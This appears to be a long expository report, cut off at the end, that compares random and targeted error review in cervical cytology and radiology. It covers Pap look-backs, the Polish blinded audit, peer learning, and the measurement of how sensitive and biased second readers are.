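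*Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly, Larson and colleagues, 2018) draws on experience at four unrelated radiology practices, where random audits had rarely found serious errors. Radiologists more often found them when they spoke to the referring doctor, compared a new scan with an old one, or saw a surgical or pathology result that contradicted the report. Clinical conferences, complaints and incident reports revealed others.

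Ideally, a department would compare every report with what eventually happened to the patient. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* calls this the definitive way to assess quality in radiology but rules it out for routine use because a diagnosis can take years to emerge and the staff time would cost too much. Starting from known errors costs less because the department follows up only the cases where something has already gone wrong.

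### The five-year look-back in cytology

When American laboratories find HSIL or cancer, they already re-read any negative slides they still have from the patient's previous five years. If a laboratory finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report. Often the mistake won't affect her care, since the new diagnosis already calls for treatment. In those cases, the re-reading mainly helps the laboratory's screeners learn.

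In *Evaluation of the 5-Year Review of Negative Cervical Smears*, Tabbara and Sidawy (1996) followed up 47 women with a new diagnosis of HSIL. Fifteen had earlier smears on which the laboratory had already reported a lesion. The other 32 had 58 earlier smears with a milder result, and re-reading raised 22 of these (38 percent) to a definite lesion, 14 of them high-grade. At 100 slides a day, a reviewer could read all 58 in under a day, whereas Tabbara and Sidawy's random sample took about 21 working days to produce roughly four changes.

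The 22 lesions came from 16 women. Looking back only one year would have revealed a miss in seven of the women, and looking back three years would have raised that to 15. Searching the fourth and fifth years back added only one more woman.

CDC's table of rescreening studies shows a similar gap elsewhere. Gatscha and colleagues compared the two kinds of review at a teaching hospital. Jones collected results for 3,762 slides from 312 laboratories that had re-examined the earlier tests of women with high-grade lesions or cancer.

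| Study | Routine review: results changed | Look-back: results changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tabbara and Sidawy | 0.2% of 2,124 | 38% of 58 (definite lesions only) |
| Gatscha and colleagues | 0.28% of 3,962 (random and high-risk slides) | 25.8% of 422 |
| Inhorn and Shalkham | 0.7% | 13.6% |
| Jones | not studied | 19.9% of 3,762 |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the look-back figures count any change to ASCUS or worse. In Jones's survey, 10.1 percent of the slides contained a definite squamous lesion. A reviewer reading 100 of those slides a day would have found about ten lesions a day, compared with less than one changed result a day in purely random samples.

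The look-back reaches few women, however, because laboratories do it only after certain results. Neal, Brainard and colleagues (2013) surveyed American laboratories for *Prospective and Retrospective Review of Gynecologic Cytopathology* and received 541 replies. At 71 percent of laboratories, only a Pap result of HSIL or worse triggered a look-back. If a woman's Pap test showed an uncertain change and her biopsy then showed a precancer, most laboratories would not have gone back to her earlier slides. The pathologists at the accompanying consensus conference recommended that a biopsy showing moderate dysplasia or worse also trigger a look-back.

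A laboratory also has to act on the errors it finds. Federal rules already require laboratories to compare high-grade Pap results with later biopsies, but Grzybicki, Vrbin and colleagues (2005) wrote that laboratories simply documented these comparisons and rarely used them to improve. Barbara Crothers, writing in CAP Today, called the comparison a powerful tool that laboratories may overlook. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (2025) found that 62.5 percent of 389 laboratories used serious conflicts between Pap tests and biopsies to monitor their pathologists. This goes beyond documentation, but the survey did not test whether it made anyone more accurate.

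### Hindsight bias and the Polish audit

The share of earlier negatives that reviewers reclassified as definite lesions varies widely between look-backs. In CDC's table, it runs from 7.5 percent in a study of 80 slides to 65 percent in a study of 17. Small samples explain some of this variation, and the reviewers' expectations may explain some too. A pathologist who knows that a woman has cancer will search her old slides harder than a screener would in routine work, and may call a few dark nuclei abnormal that would pass as harmless on another woman's slide. This hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it, makes the original screener look more careless than she was.

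The usual remedy is to mix the slides in question with ordinary ones without telling the reviewers which is which. *Smear misclassification in a cervical cancer screening programme*, a Danish study, compared 60 women who developed cancer after negative smears with 300 who did not, matched on age, year of first negative smear and number of negative smears.

Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, audited Poland's national screening programme by linking about three million smears from 2010 to 2013 to the national cancer registry. They found 613 negative smears from women who were diagnosed with cervical cancer within 42 months. Randomly re-reading a tenth of the programme's negatives, or nearly 300,000 slides, would have included only about 61 of those smears.

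For each of the 613, Macios and colleagues drew two "blinding slides" at random from the same laboratory's screening work. Three pathologists, each with over 30 years' experience, read the mixed set independently. They knew the study's purpose, but not which slides, or how many, came from women who later had cancer. A slide's final result was the one at least two of them agreed on. Some laboratories had already destroyed their old slides, as the law allowed, and one refused to send any. After these losses and some exclusions, the analysis covered 374 of the 613.

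| Majority verdict | Negatives followed by cancer (374) | Ordinary negatives (830) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| – of which high-grade | 42.5% | 12.3% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory slide | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No majority | 8.6% | 6.4% |

Macios and colleagues concluded that misreading was the main reason for the false negatives, but the pathologists also called nearly a quarter of the ordinary negatives, which were included for blinding, abnormal. If they were right about those, Polish screeners, who reported only 2.6 percent of all smears as abnormal, would have been missing about nine in ten abnormal slides. It is much more likely that the pathologists were too ready to see abnormalities. They knew they were auditing false negatives, so they were probably suspicious of every slide, even though they didn't know which ones those were. Without the blinding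 slides, an auditor would have had only the first column of figures and would have decided that screeners had misread more than half of the slides.

The second column can be used to correct the first. Suppose the pathologists recognised every truly abnormal slide, but also called 23.9 percent of normal slides abnormal. If a share s of the slides followed by cancer really contained a lesion, then

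s + 0.239 × (1 − s) = 0.546

which gives s = 0.40. On these assumptions, about 40 percent of the negatives before cancer showed a lesion that a screener could have seen, instead of 55 percent. The share would be higher if the pathologists overlooked some real lesions or if some of the ordinary negatives were genuine misses. Even 40 percent is a far richer source of errors than any random sample.

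The audit is less useful for judging a particular screener. It is hard to blame one for calling a slide negative when three of the country's most experienced pathologists disagree so much about it. All three gave the same general verdict on only 40 percent of the slides followed by cancer. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for those slides and 0.14 for the blinding slides.

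A second reading could not have caught some of the cancers, because the pathologists confirmed 91 of the 374 slides as negative. In those cases, either the sample had missed the lesion or the cancer had grown quickly, so training screeners would do little to help. The odds of a truly negative slide were nearly four times as high for adenocarcinoma, which arises in glandular cells, as for squamous cancer.

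The American look-back rule does not require blinded re-reading. A laboratory normally knows why it is re-reading a patient's old tests, so the yields of 10 to 38 percent above probably include a fair number of changes a blinded reader would not have made.

### A year of random review against a year of submitted errors

Jason Itri and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2018. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes the study, which covered ten radiologists in an abdominal imaging department. They spent one year reviewing random cases in the style of RADPEER and another submitting cases in which they had come across a diagnostic error, which they discussed at a regular conference.

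| | Random review | Submitted cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor errors | 44 | 60 |
| Significant errors | 0 | 94 |
| Major errors | 0 | 36 |

The radiologists found 130 significant or major errors by submitting cases and none by reviewing random ones. They had also been skipping complicated CT and MRI scans during random review because those took longer. They discussed more of these scans when they submitted cases.

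Random review's count of zero serious errors is suspiciously low. At the 0.4 percent rate of serious discrepancies in the College's 2009 white paper, 1,700 reviews should produce about seven, and the chance of finding none is roughly one in a thousand. The scales are not identical, but the reviewers probably overlooked serious errors, avoided the cases that contained them or graded them as minor. The study is good evidence that submitted cases revealed more serious errors than random review as this department practised it. A more careful random review would presumably have found some of them, but a sample of that size would not have contained 130 at any ordinary error rate.

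### Peer learning

Itri's second year used a form of peer learning, which David Larson and colleagues proposed in the journal *Radiology* in 2017 to replace scored review. They were responding to a 2015 report on diagnostic error by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. According to PSL Hub's *Peer feedback, learning, and improvement*, that report called for a nonpunitive culture and stressed that picking out individuals' errors had been ineffective.

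Donnelly and Larson, with two colleagues, later described how it works. Radiologists submit any case they think is worth discussing. They label it a "learning opportunity", for an apparent error or a problem with the system, or a "great call", for a correct reading that another radiologist could well have got wrong, but they do not grade it. The radiologist who read the scan gets confidential feedback. A committee or organiser then looks for patterns among the submissions and picks the most instructive for a group conference, with the names of the patient and the radiologist removed. If the cause was a faulty process, such as a poor way of passing on urgent results, someone takes responsibility for fixing it.

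Larson said in *Peerless Review*, a magazine feature on the new method, that his group at Cincinnati Children's Hospital got through up to 30 cases an hour in its conferences. A missed fracture might take only a moment, while a misinterpretation needed more discussion.

One argument against scores is how people behave when colleagues grade them. Donnelly and colleagues recalled meetings at which radiologists argued about which score an error deserved and hardly discussed how to prevent it. In Radiology Business' *A veteran of the peer-review wars shares a novel approach*, Larson said that when a frustrated leader makes scoring compulsory, radiologists "hide their mistakes, game the system, and protect their friends". Radiologists who are useful coaches may be reluctant to grade their colleagues, and departments that ask them to do both at once tend to lose the coaching.

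Lee, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to Peer Learning*, compared the two systems at Einstein Healthcare Network in Philadelphia. In 2018, the radiologists selected cases at random, scored them on a scale based on RADPEER and identified five significant discrepancies over the year. In 2019, under peer learning, they submitted 416 cases.

These numbers are not directly comparable. Of the 416 cases, 146 were great calls, which were not errors. The other 270 were learning opportunities that could be of any importance, whereas all five from 2018 were clinically significant. Of the 270, 187 were failures to see something, 35 were failures of reasoning, and the rest were problems with reports, communication and other matters. The count still suggests that people were much more willing to bring mistakes forward, but it does not mean the department found 83 times as many serious errors.

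All 22 radiologists surveyed replied, and 17 thought peer learning gave them more chances to learn, though nine found the old system easier to use. The new system asked each radiologist for at least two reviews a month, or 24 a year, but the average was under 17, so even an enthusiastic department can struggle to get people to submit cases.

Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts offers a cleaner comparison because it counted discrepancies separately from great calls. Jennifer Broder, who led the change there, told Orenstein that radiologists reported 64 discrepancies in ten months under RADPEER and 488 in ten months of peer learning, along with 396 great calls. Under RADPEER, 99 percent of their scores had been 1, for agreement, a figure Broder did not believe. Some radiologists had skipped cases that contained a mistake because they felt uncomfortable reviewing them.

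All of these studies counted reported errors, and none tested whether radiologists made fewer errors afterwards. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their evidence was anecdotal apart from surveys of their own staff. A sensible test would be to give a department's radiologists a set of scans with known answers before it switched systems and again a year or two later, and compare their scores with those of radiologists in a department that kept the old system.

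### What a department gives up

A department that relies on submitted cases can't calculate an error rate, because nobody records how many correct reports colleagues saw. If submissions fall from 400 one year to 200 the next, the radiologists may have made half as many errors, or they may have lost interest in submitting them.

Voluntary submission also makes it unfair to compare individuals. A radiologist who reads scans before cancer surgery will hear about many mistakes, since a surgeon soon sees whether the report was right. A colleague who reads ankle X-rays may never hear about a missed hairline fracture that healed by itself. A popular radiologist might also have fewer mistakes submitted than an equally accurate but unpopular one.

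Larson and colleagues called it "an acceptable tradeoff" to stop using peer review data to judge competence, Health Imaging reported, because those data were biased and unreliable anyway. In *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020) went further and wrote that nearly 20 years of scored review had not been shown to improve radiologists' performance or to measure it validly. The suspicious zero in Itri's study, the 99 percent agreement at Lahey and the poor agreement among reviewers about which RADPEER score an error deserves all support their criticism.

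This argument is strong for departments that would otherwise use RADPEER, but weaker against random review in general. A department could hide the first radiologist's name and the later scans from the reviewer, which should reduce favouritism and hindsight bias. It would still know how many studies were reviewed, which it needs to calculate an error rate.

Giving up random review matters most if a radiologist is dangerously bad. Honest random review would soon expose such a doctor, but if colleagues submit only the errors they happen to see, the doctor could go unnoticed for a long time. Larson and colleagues replied that managers can watch for complaints from referring doctors, anonymous evaluations by trainees and serious incidents. They admitted that this was far from perfect but thought it was probably as accurate as sampled peer review. Donnelly and colleagues would investigate a radiologist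 suspected of poor performance through a separate, formal process, so that nobody comes to fear the learning conference.

*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that scored review also very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist. Reviewers may have concealed poor performance, or there may have been few such radiologists to find. Larson and colleagues' best suggestion is to test radiologists on simulated or known cases, as some companies that read scans remotely have begun to do. A test has a known number of cases with a right answer for each, and it doesn't depend on one colleague's willingness to criticise another. But it can't show how carefully radiologists read at the end of a long shift when they don't know they are being watched.

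The practical guide to peer learning reports disagreement among its own contributors about whether to drop random audit. Some of their institutions had abandoned it or were thinking of doing so, because it took a lot of time and found few useful cases. Others kept it because it picked up poorly structured reports and inappropriate follow-up advice. Those faults may never lead to a complaint or a surprising biopsy, so a department that waits for later events may never learn of them.

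Errors that later events reveal usually come to light too late to help the patient. The 10 percent Pap review can still correct a miss in time, whereas all 374 women in the Polish audit already had invasive cancer. The usual reply is that peer learning and look-backs protect future patients, which is reasonable but depends on the unproven assumption that readers improve. The delay matters less in radiology, because basic RADPEER review is slow too. A referring doctor who questions a report the same afternoon may reveal an error months before RADPEER would.

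### What the rules accept in 2025 and 2026

American cytology laboratories must still do the look-back as well as the random 10 percent review, though they can do more of either than the rules require. The College of American Pathologists also included the look-back in the accreditation checklist that PathologyOutlines consulted in 2023.

Radiology departments have more freedom. When Orenstein's article appeared in 2019, certifying and regulatory bodies had not officially recognised peer learning, and Larson thought some hesitated because it lacked numbers. But the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires ongoing evaluation of each doctor but not an error rate. Lee and colleagues noted that it accepts qualitative data, so Einstein recorded whether radiologists submitted their cases and attended conferences. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic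 and Beyond* reports that another department's programme, which combines compulsory and voluntary submissions, meets the peer review requirements of the Joint Commission, the American College of Radiology and the Medicare agency.

Many radiologists seem to have switched to peer learning already. A majority of the 547 who answered a national survey said they worked under it, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. The researchers had emailed more than 17,000 people, so about 3 percent responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. About 45 percent were dissatisfied with their current programme, and nearly all of them complained that they learned too little from it. In 2025, *Feedback in radiology* recommended regular anonymous meetings that cover good catches as well as mistakes.

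The American College of Radiology plans to combine the two methods in a program called RADPEER QI. The program could still produce an error rate while gathering more mistakes to study, if radiologists trust that nobody will grade them on the cases they submit for learning.

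## Do second readers see and report the errors in front of them?

However a laboratory or hospital chooses which cases to re-read, it finds an error only if the second reader notices it, judges it to be an error, and is willing to report it. Some errors are lost at each step, which leaves some patients with a wrong result and makes the calculated error rate too low.

### What second readers overlooked in the AutoPap trial

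The most direct measurement for Pap tests comes from *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001), which analysed 25,124 slides from a two-arm trial. In one arm, laboratories followed ordinary practice, including routine manual re-reading of some negative slides. In the other, AutoPap, the machine that ranks slides by how likely they are to be abnormal, guided both the first and second readings.

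| | Routine manual re-reading | Re-reading directed by AutoPap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed slides found (ASCUS or worse) | 11 | 80 |
| Missed slides overlooked again | 73% | 34% |
| Missed slides available to find (implied) | about 41 | about 121 |
| Fall in the laboratory's false-negative rate | under 1 point | 5.7 points |
| Overlooked again, counting only LSIL or worse | 100% | 58.8% |

The 73 percent appears to cover only the abnormal slides that first readers had called negative and that were then read again. If the 11 slides that reviewers found are the other 27 percent, there were about 41 in all, which is plausible. If 80 corrections lowered the false-negative rate by 5.7 points, the trial contained about 1,400 abnormal slides. First readers missed less than a quarter of them, or at most about 340, so a random tenth of the missed slides would be up to 34.

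With only 41 slides, the share that manual reviewers found could plausibly be from 16 to 42 percent. The range for the AutoPap group is 57 to 74 percent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for definite lesions are much less certain. A miss rate of 58.8 percent corresponds to 10 missed lesions out of 17, and the manual group probably had fewer than 17 definite lesions. If it had only five and reviewers missed them all, their true sensitivity could still be as high as 45 percent.

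AutoPap did better partly because its reviewers were given about three times as many missed slides, and partly because they found about two and a half times as large a share of them. Selection alone explains only the first difference.

NeoPath, AutoPap's manufacturer, stood to benefit if manual re-reading looked bad in this trial. In September 1996, FDA's advisers had rejected its application to use the machine for first readings, and the company came back with new data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes the study behind the approval as covering more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. If these are the same trial, about a fifth of the slides dropped out before the analysis. The trial may also have made manual re-reading look better than it is in ordinary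 work, because cytotechnologists may take more care than usual when they know they are in a trial.

The result also lowers the estimate of how much a brief second look can achieve. In the British-style studies, a brief look found an estimated 47 percent as many abnormal slides as a full re-reading. If a full re-reading finds only 27 percent of the misses, the brief look finds about 13 percent. Fully re-reading a random tenth of the slides would find under 3 percent, so the brief look is still better, but both methods leave most misses uncorrected.

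### Why the second reader sees less

People who re-read negatives expect to find nothing, and they are nearly always right. In the trial, first readers called about one slide in 18 abnormal. Of the slides they called negative, at most about one in 70 was actually abnormal.

This difference should change how a careful reader treats a doubtful cell. Suppose one kind of dark nucleus is ten times as common on abnormal slides as on normal ones. A slide with that nucleus has about a 37 percent chance of being abnormal at the first reading and about a 12 percent chance at the second. A reader who is equally attentive both times could reasonably send such a slide to a pathologist at the first reading but pass one like it at the second.

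But attention probably does fall. Gary Gill, a cytology consultant, argued this to a federal advisory committee on laboratories. In *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012), he wrote that few people in the field understand how attention declines during long periods of screening or how many breaks screeners need to maintain it. He also pointed out that laboratories try to detect human errors by repeating the process that produced them.

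The slides are also harder. A trained person has already looked at each of these lesions and either missed it or judged it normal. Even a second reader just as skilled and careful as the first would find a smaller share of them than of lesions in general, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness for the whole 73 percent.

AutoPap's reviewers may have done better because they expected to find more, or because the machine selected slides whose abnormal cells were easier to recognise on a second look. A laboratory could separate these explanations by giving reviewers a mixture of machine-selected and random slides without telling them which were which.

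Gill also thought that reviewers have little incentive to do the job well. Finding a miss means more work and perhaps an awkward conversation with a colleague, while finding nothing makes the whole laboratory look good. Careless reviewers can also appear accurate, because most slides are normal. In the trial, a reviewer who passed every slide without looking would have been right more than 98 percent of the time.

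### How a poor check makes a laboratory look good

In Gill's most striking example, a laboratory re-read 200,000 Pap tests over three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. Gill cites a 1997 paper by Krieger, who had co-written a defense of random rescreening three years earlier.

If the 65 cytotechnologists had equal shares, reviewers re-read about 3,100 slides from each. In Krieger's own figures for a large laboratory, 0.3 to 0.7 percent of negatives were changed. Even at 0.3 percent, reviewers should have found about nine errors per person, and the chance of finding none for a given person is about one in 10,000. Gill concluded that laboratories like this one deceive themselves. However, he did not state the laboratory's threshold for an error, which greatly affects these odds. In the random samples that the English guide used, a full re-reading found a high-grade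 lesion on only two or three slides in 10,000. If the laboratory counted only those as errors, about half of its cytotechnologists would have had none by chance.

His arithmetic on error rates is easier to check. Very different laboratories can all report a false-negative rate close to CDC's floor of 5 percent.

| Abnormal slides found at first reading | Missed, out of 100 | Share of misses that reviewers find | Misses found | Apparent false-negative rate |
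| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 25% | 5 | 5.9% |
| 70% | 30 | 12.5% | 3.75 | 5.1% |

The last laboratory misses three times as many lesions as the first but reports a slightly better figure, which is why Gill called the 5 percent floor "potentially dangerously misleading".

Another result in CDC's table of rescreening studies casts more doubt on Tabbara and Sidawy's false-negative rate of 1.6 percent. Yobs and colleagues had 19,474 consecutive smears re-read at two university medical centres and reported a rate of 30 percent. They counted only squamous lesions, a stricter threshold that should have lowered their rate. The laboratories may have differed in quality, but a nearly twentyfold difference between academic centres suggests that the second readers differed too.

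A laboratory can correct for an imperfect check if it knows how good the check is:

corrected false-negative rate ≈ observed false-negative rate ÷ reviewer sensitivity

The invented laboratory at the start of this report calculated that it missed 7 percent of abnormal slides, but its reviewers found only 30 percent of the misses they re-read. Dividing 7 by 0.3 gives about 23 percent, which is much closer to the true rate of 20 percent. It is slightly too high because the extra misses also increase the total number of abnormal slides, which is the denominator. The laboratory can get the exact rate by correcting the number of misses first. Its estimate of 150 misses becomes 150 ÷ 0.3, or 500, and 500 out of 2,500 abnormal slides is 20 percent.

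Borrowing the sensitivity from another study would be risky. At the trial's sensitivity of 27 percent, a laboratory that reports a 5 percent false-negative rate would have a true rate of about 16 percent. But across the trial's range of 16 to 42 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 11 to 25 percent, so the laboratory's performance could be good or worrying.

When reviewers overlook misses, weak screeners are also harder to identify, even if reviewers treat every screener alike. If a typical screener has 10 misses in a year's sample and a weaker one has 20, reviewers who find every miss can identify about 84 percent of the weaker screeners. Reviewers who find only 27 percent of misses would expect to find about three for the typical screener and five for the weaker one. To keep the share of typical screeners wrongly flagged near 6 percent, the laboratory would have to flag only those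 with six or more, which would identify just 45 percent of the weaker screeners.

False alarms can make the rate look better still. May (1974), in *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, worked through older data on 24,103 women, of whom 516 had positive tests. He estimated that the tests had missed 225 women with cancer or carcinoma in situ. Dividing 225 by the sum of 516 and 225 gives a false-negative rate of 30 percent. But biopsies suggested that 362 of the 516 positives were false alarms, leaving 154 real cases. The proper calculation is 225 divided by 379, or 59 percent. (Since May was comparing tests with biopsies, his misses include lesions that never reached the slide.)

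May also stressed that these numbers rested on little evidence. The estimate of 225 came from nine cancers found among women whose tests had not led to a biopsy recommendation. Uncertainty about the four cases from the normal group alone meant the true rate could have been anywhere from 46 to 74 percent.

### Measuring the checkers

Ordinary rescreening can't show how many errors the reviewers missed, because none of the slides has a known answer. In rapid prescreening, a colleague looks briefly at every slide before the full reading, so the abnormal slides that the full readers find can be used to check how many of them the prescreeners missed.

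Suppose full readers find 900 abnormal slides, and the prescreeners had flagged 585 of them, or 65 percent. The prescreeners also flagged 52 abnormal slides that the full readers then missed. If the prescreeners catch 65 percent of the slides that full readers miss too, the full readers must have missed 52 ÷ 0.65, or 80, abnormal slides. Their false-negative rate is then 80 in 980, or about 8 percent. Counting only the 52 known misses would give 5.5 percent.

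*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* used this approach on 51,792 routine smears at the McGill University Health Center in Montreal. Over 16 months, up to 15 cytotechnologists prescreened the slides, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each, and pathologists decided the result for any slide that the prescreener or the full reader flagged. The laboratory's corrected sensitivity at the threshold of uncertain change was 85 percent in the first eight months and 88 percent in the next eight, well below the 95 percent or more that most American laboratories report from rescreening.

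Individual cytotechnologists' sensitivity ranged from 64 to 100 percent, though some of this spread must be chance. One read only 281 slides, which would include about nine abnormal ones at the laboratory's usual rate. A reader with a true sensitivity of 85 percent would find all nine nearly a quarter of the time.

Even the corrected figures may understate how many abnormal slides full readers miss. The calculation assumes that prescreeners are as good at spotting these slides as they are at spotting the ones full readers find. But if a few abnormal cells are hard for one person to see, they are probably hard for the other too, so prescreeners probably catch fewer of the misses than the calculation assumes. This might explain some of the gap between the McGill results and the sensitivity of about 80 percent in large blinded studies.

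The McGill researchers also tried a simpler substitute, the share of slides that each cytotechnologist called abnormal. In the first period, this share had a correlation of 0.83 with sensitivity (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation fell to 0.28 in the second period, and there was none among a group of readers selected to have a combined sensitivity of 95 percent. A very low abnormal rate can therefore help identify bad screeners in a laboratory that makes many mistakes, but the rate is of little use for distinguishing among good ones.

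Experts can also find errors that both readers overlook by examining a random sample of the slides on which the readers agree. In a trial of a different slide-imaging system, readers in both arms called the same 8,550 slides negative. Experts checked 428 of these and judged that three showed an uncertain change. If the sample was typical, about 60 of the 8,550 were abnormal, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 170. This check doesn't assume that the two readers make independent mistakes, but it takes a lot of expert time to find very few errors.

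A laboratory can also test reviewers by secretly adding slides it knows are abnormal. If reviewers flag 15 of 50 added slides, their sensitivity is about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 19 to 44 percent. Adding one slide a week would provide 50 in a year and would barely change what a reviewer expects to see, since the legal maximum is 500 slides per work week. Adding many more would make abnormal slides common enough to keep reviewers unusually alert, so the test would overstate their normal sensitivity.

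The choice of seeded slides matters just as much. A textbook high-grade lesion that everybody recognised the first time is too easy. Slides that a screener missed and a later review caught would be a fairer test, provided several experts agree that they are abnormal. The seeds also need to look like current work, because a faded label or an old ink mark would identify them as seeds. Seeded abnormal slides test whether reviewers are too ready to pass a slide, while the ordinary slides that Macios and colleagues mixed into their audit tested whether reviewers were too ready to call one abnormal.

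### Radiologists often disagree about what counts as an error

Radiologists can disagree about an error even when somebody shows it to them. *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings with the Radpeer* (2012) tested this with 25 cases from a department's quality database in which a reviewer had reported a discrepancy. Twenty-one specialist radiologists saw the anonymized images, the reason for the scan and a description of the discrepancy, and scored each case on the four-point RADPEER scale used at the time. They didn't have to find the discrepancy, so the test measured only their judgement of it.

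Their agreement in the Polish audit was barely better than chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.11 on the full scale. Many departments send only scores of 3 and 4 for further review, so the researchers also grouped the scores that way, but kappa was still just 0.20. They found no significant differences in agreement when they analysed subspecialists' scores separately.

In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists also disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. But a single dissenter among the 21 was enough to break a consensus. If each radiologist had independently sided with the majority 93 percent of the time, they would still have been split on about 20 cases. The low kappas are better evidence of a problem. They come from cases that had already caused a dispute. Agreement would presumably be higher in everyday work, where most reports are plainly correct, but the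 disputed cases determine a radiologist's record.

A radiologist who receives a 3 from one colleague might easily have received a 2 from another. A department could have several people score each serious discrepancy, although that would leave less time for reviewing other cases.

### Silence and retaliation

Some reviewers see an error and don't report it. In an American College of Radiology survey about RADPEER, a third of respondents admitted people at their practice under-reported disagreements. Most said they did peer review only to satisfy accreditation and hospital requirements. The survey couldn't show how many errors went unreported, but its results are consistent with the implausibly high 99 percent agreement at Lahey Hospital.

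Researchers in one American department followed 13 neuroradiologists for two years to see whether those who received criticism responded by criticising others. The department's software avoided several of RADPEER's weaknesses. It picked reports at random from the previous 24 hours and hid the names of both the reader and the reviewer, though a determined reviewer could use hospital records to find out who had read a scan. Each radiologist had to review at least 3 cases for every 100 they read, and part of their annual bonus depended on doing so.

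The radiologists submitted 486 criticisms, counting both significant and minor misses. They submitted 14 percent more criticisms (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 21 percent) for each one they received in the same half-month. Receiving five would nearly double the number a radiologist submitted. The researchers found no such increase in the following half-month.

They suspected retaliation, partly because the link was statistically significant for minor criticisms but not for serious ones. This is weak evidence, because the estimated effect of a serious criticism was twice as large. That estimate was also much less precise, and its range just included zero. Showing that the two effects differ would require comparing them directly.

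The researchers also couldn't tell whether a radiologist gave or received criticism first within a half-month. A radiologist might have criticised a colleague on the 3rd and been criticised on the 12th. If everybody rushed to finish their reviews at the same time, they would all give and receive more criticism in that period without any ill feeling. The researchers acknowledged that being criticised may also have reminded people to review more carefully. Because names were hidden, a radiologist who wanted revenge would probably have criticised the wrong person.

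Reviewers applied different standards. The most critical radiologist submitted an average of 3.3 criticisms per half-month, compared with a group average of 0.75. Some of that difference could reflect a heavier workload, but because one reviewer submitted so many of the criticisms, it is hard to treat their number as a count of errors.

### When reviewers make the error rate too high

Reviewers who overlook or conceal errors make the recorded error rate too low, but reviewers also criticise correct reports, which raises it. A computer simulation published in 2024 shows how much this can distort the rate. In it, 100 simulated radiologists graded a condition, such as a torn knee ligament, as absent or mild, moderate, or severe, and each graded 17 percent of scans wrongly. Simulated reviewers with error rates of 13, 17 and 22 percent then re-read 90 scans from each radiologist.

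When the simulated department counted every disagreement as the first radiologist's mistake, the measured error rate was about 26 percent, or 9 points too high. A rough calculation explains why. If both people are wrong 17 percent of the time, the first is wrong and the second right in 0.17 × 0.83, or 14 percent, of cases. The reverse happens just as often. The department therefore blames the first radiologist for about 28 percent of the scans, half of which he or she graded correctly. (The simulated rate was probably a little lower because some grades are harder than others, so both people tended to go wrong on the same scans.)

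Having three reviewers vote on each scan reduced the overstatement to about 3 points, but took three times as many readings per scan. The researchers proposed a Bayesian method that needs fewer readings. Three reviewers first re-read 300 scans, and the method uses their pattern of agreement to estimate how likely each kind of disagreement is to reflect a real error. Each remaining scan then needs only one reviewer. For example, if the first radiologist sees nothing wrong and the reviewer sees a moderate injury, the method estimates a 60 percent chance that the reviewer is right, a 34 percent chance that the first radiologist is right, and a 6 percent chance that both are wrong. It therefore adds 0.66 of an error to the first radiologist's record instead of a whole one.

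In the simulation, the Bayesian method came within about 0.6 points of the true rate, using the same total number of readings as single review. When all the reviewers were worse than the radiologists they checked, single review overstated the rate by 15 points and the Bayesian method overstated it by about 1.

This method has not yet been shown to work in a real department, and several of the researchers work for a company with a patent pending on it. It learns from agreement among reviewers, so if they all tend to overlook the same subtle injury, it will count their agreement as accuracy. It needs separate estimates for each condition, which makes it better suited to grading knee ligaments than to the open-ended search for anything wrong on a chest CT. It also can't remove much of the uncertainty that comes from small samples of one radiologist's work. Even with perfect reviewers, a rate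 measured from 90 scans could by chance be 8 percentage points above or below the true 17 percent.

The direction of the bias depends on how often reviewers overlook errors and how often they dispute correct reports:

recorded error rate = (true error rate × share of errors reported) + (share of reports that are correct × share of those disputed)

| Example (invented) | True error rate | Errors reported | Correct reports disputed | Recorded error rate |
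| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare errors, no false criticism | 1% | 30% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Rare errors, some false criticism | 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Common errors in grading | 17% | 85% | 14% | 26% |

In the second example, reviewers miss most of the errors, and nearly nine in ten of their criticisms are wrong. They still record more than twice the true error rate, because there are so many correct reports for them to dispute.

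American Pap laboratories are probably closest to the first example, since a pathologist has to confirm an abnormal finding before it changes a result. Their error rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The expert pathologists in the Polish audit had the opposite problem, which makes an error rate too high. In RADPEER, reviewers under-report some errors and disagree about what counts as one, so a department can't tell from the scores alone whether its recorded rate is too low or too high. To find out, it would have to give reviewers some reports with known errors and some that a panel has confirmed as correct, then count the reviewers' mistakes on each kind.

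## What targeted review misses and how a random sample can cover it

Targeted review finds more errors per hour than random review, and some of its supporters would drop the random sample altogether. Raab, for instance, proposed re-reading only the smears of women with a history of cervical disease. Whether that is wise depends on how many errors are in the other smears, which a laboratory can't tell if it never re-reads any of them.

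### Small risks in a large group

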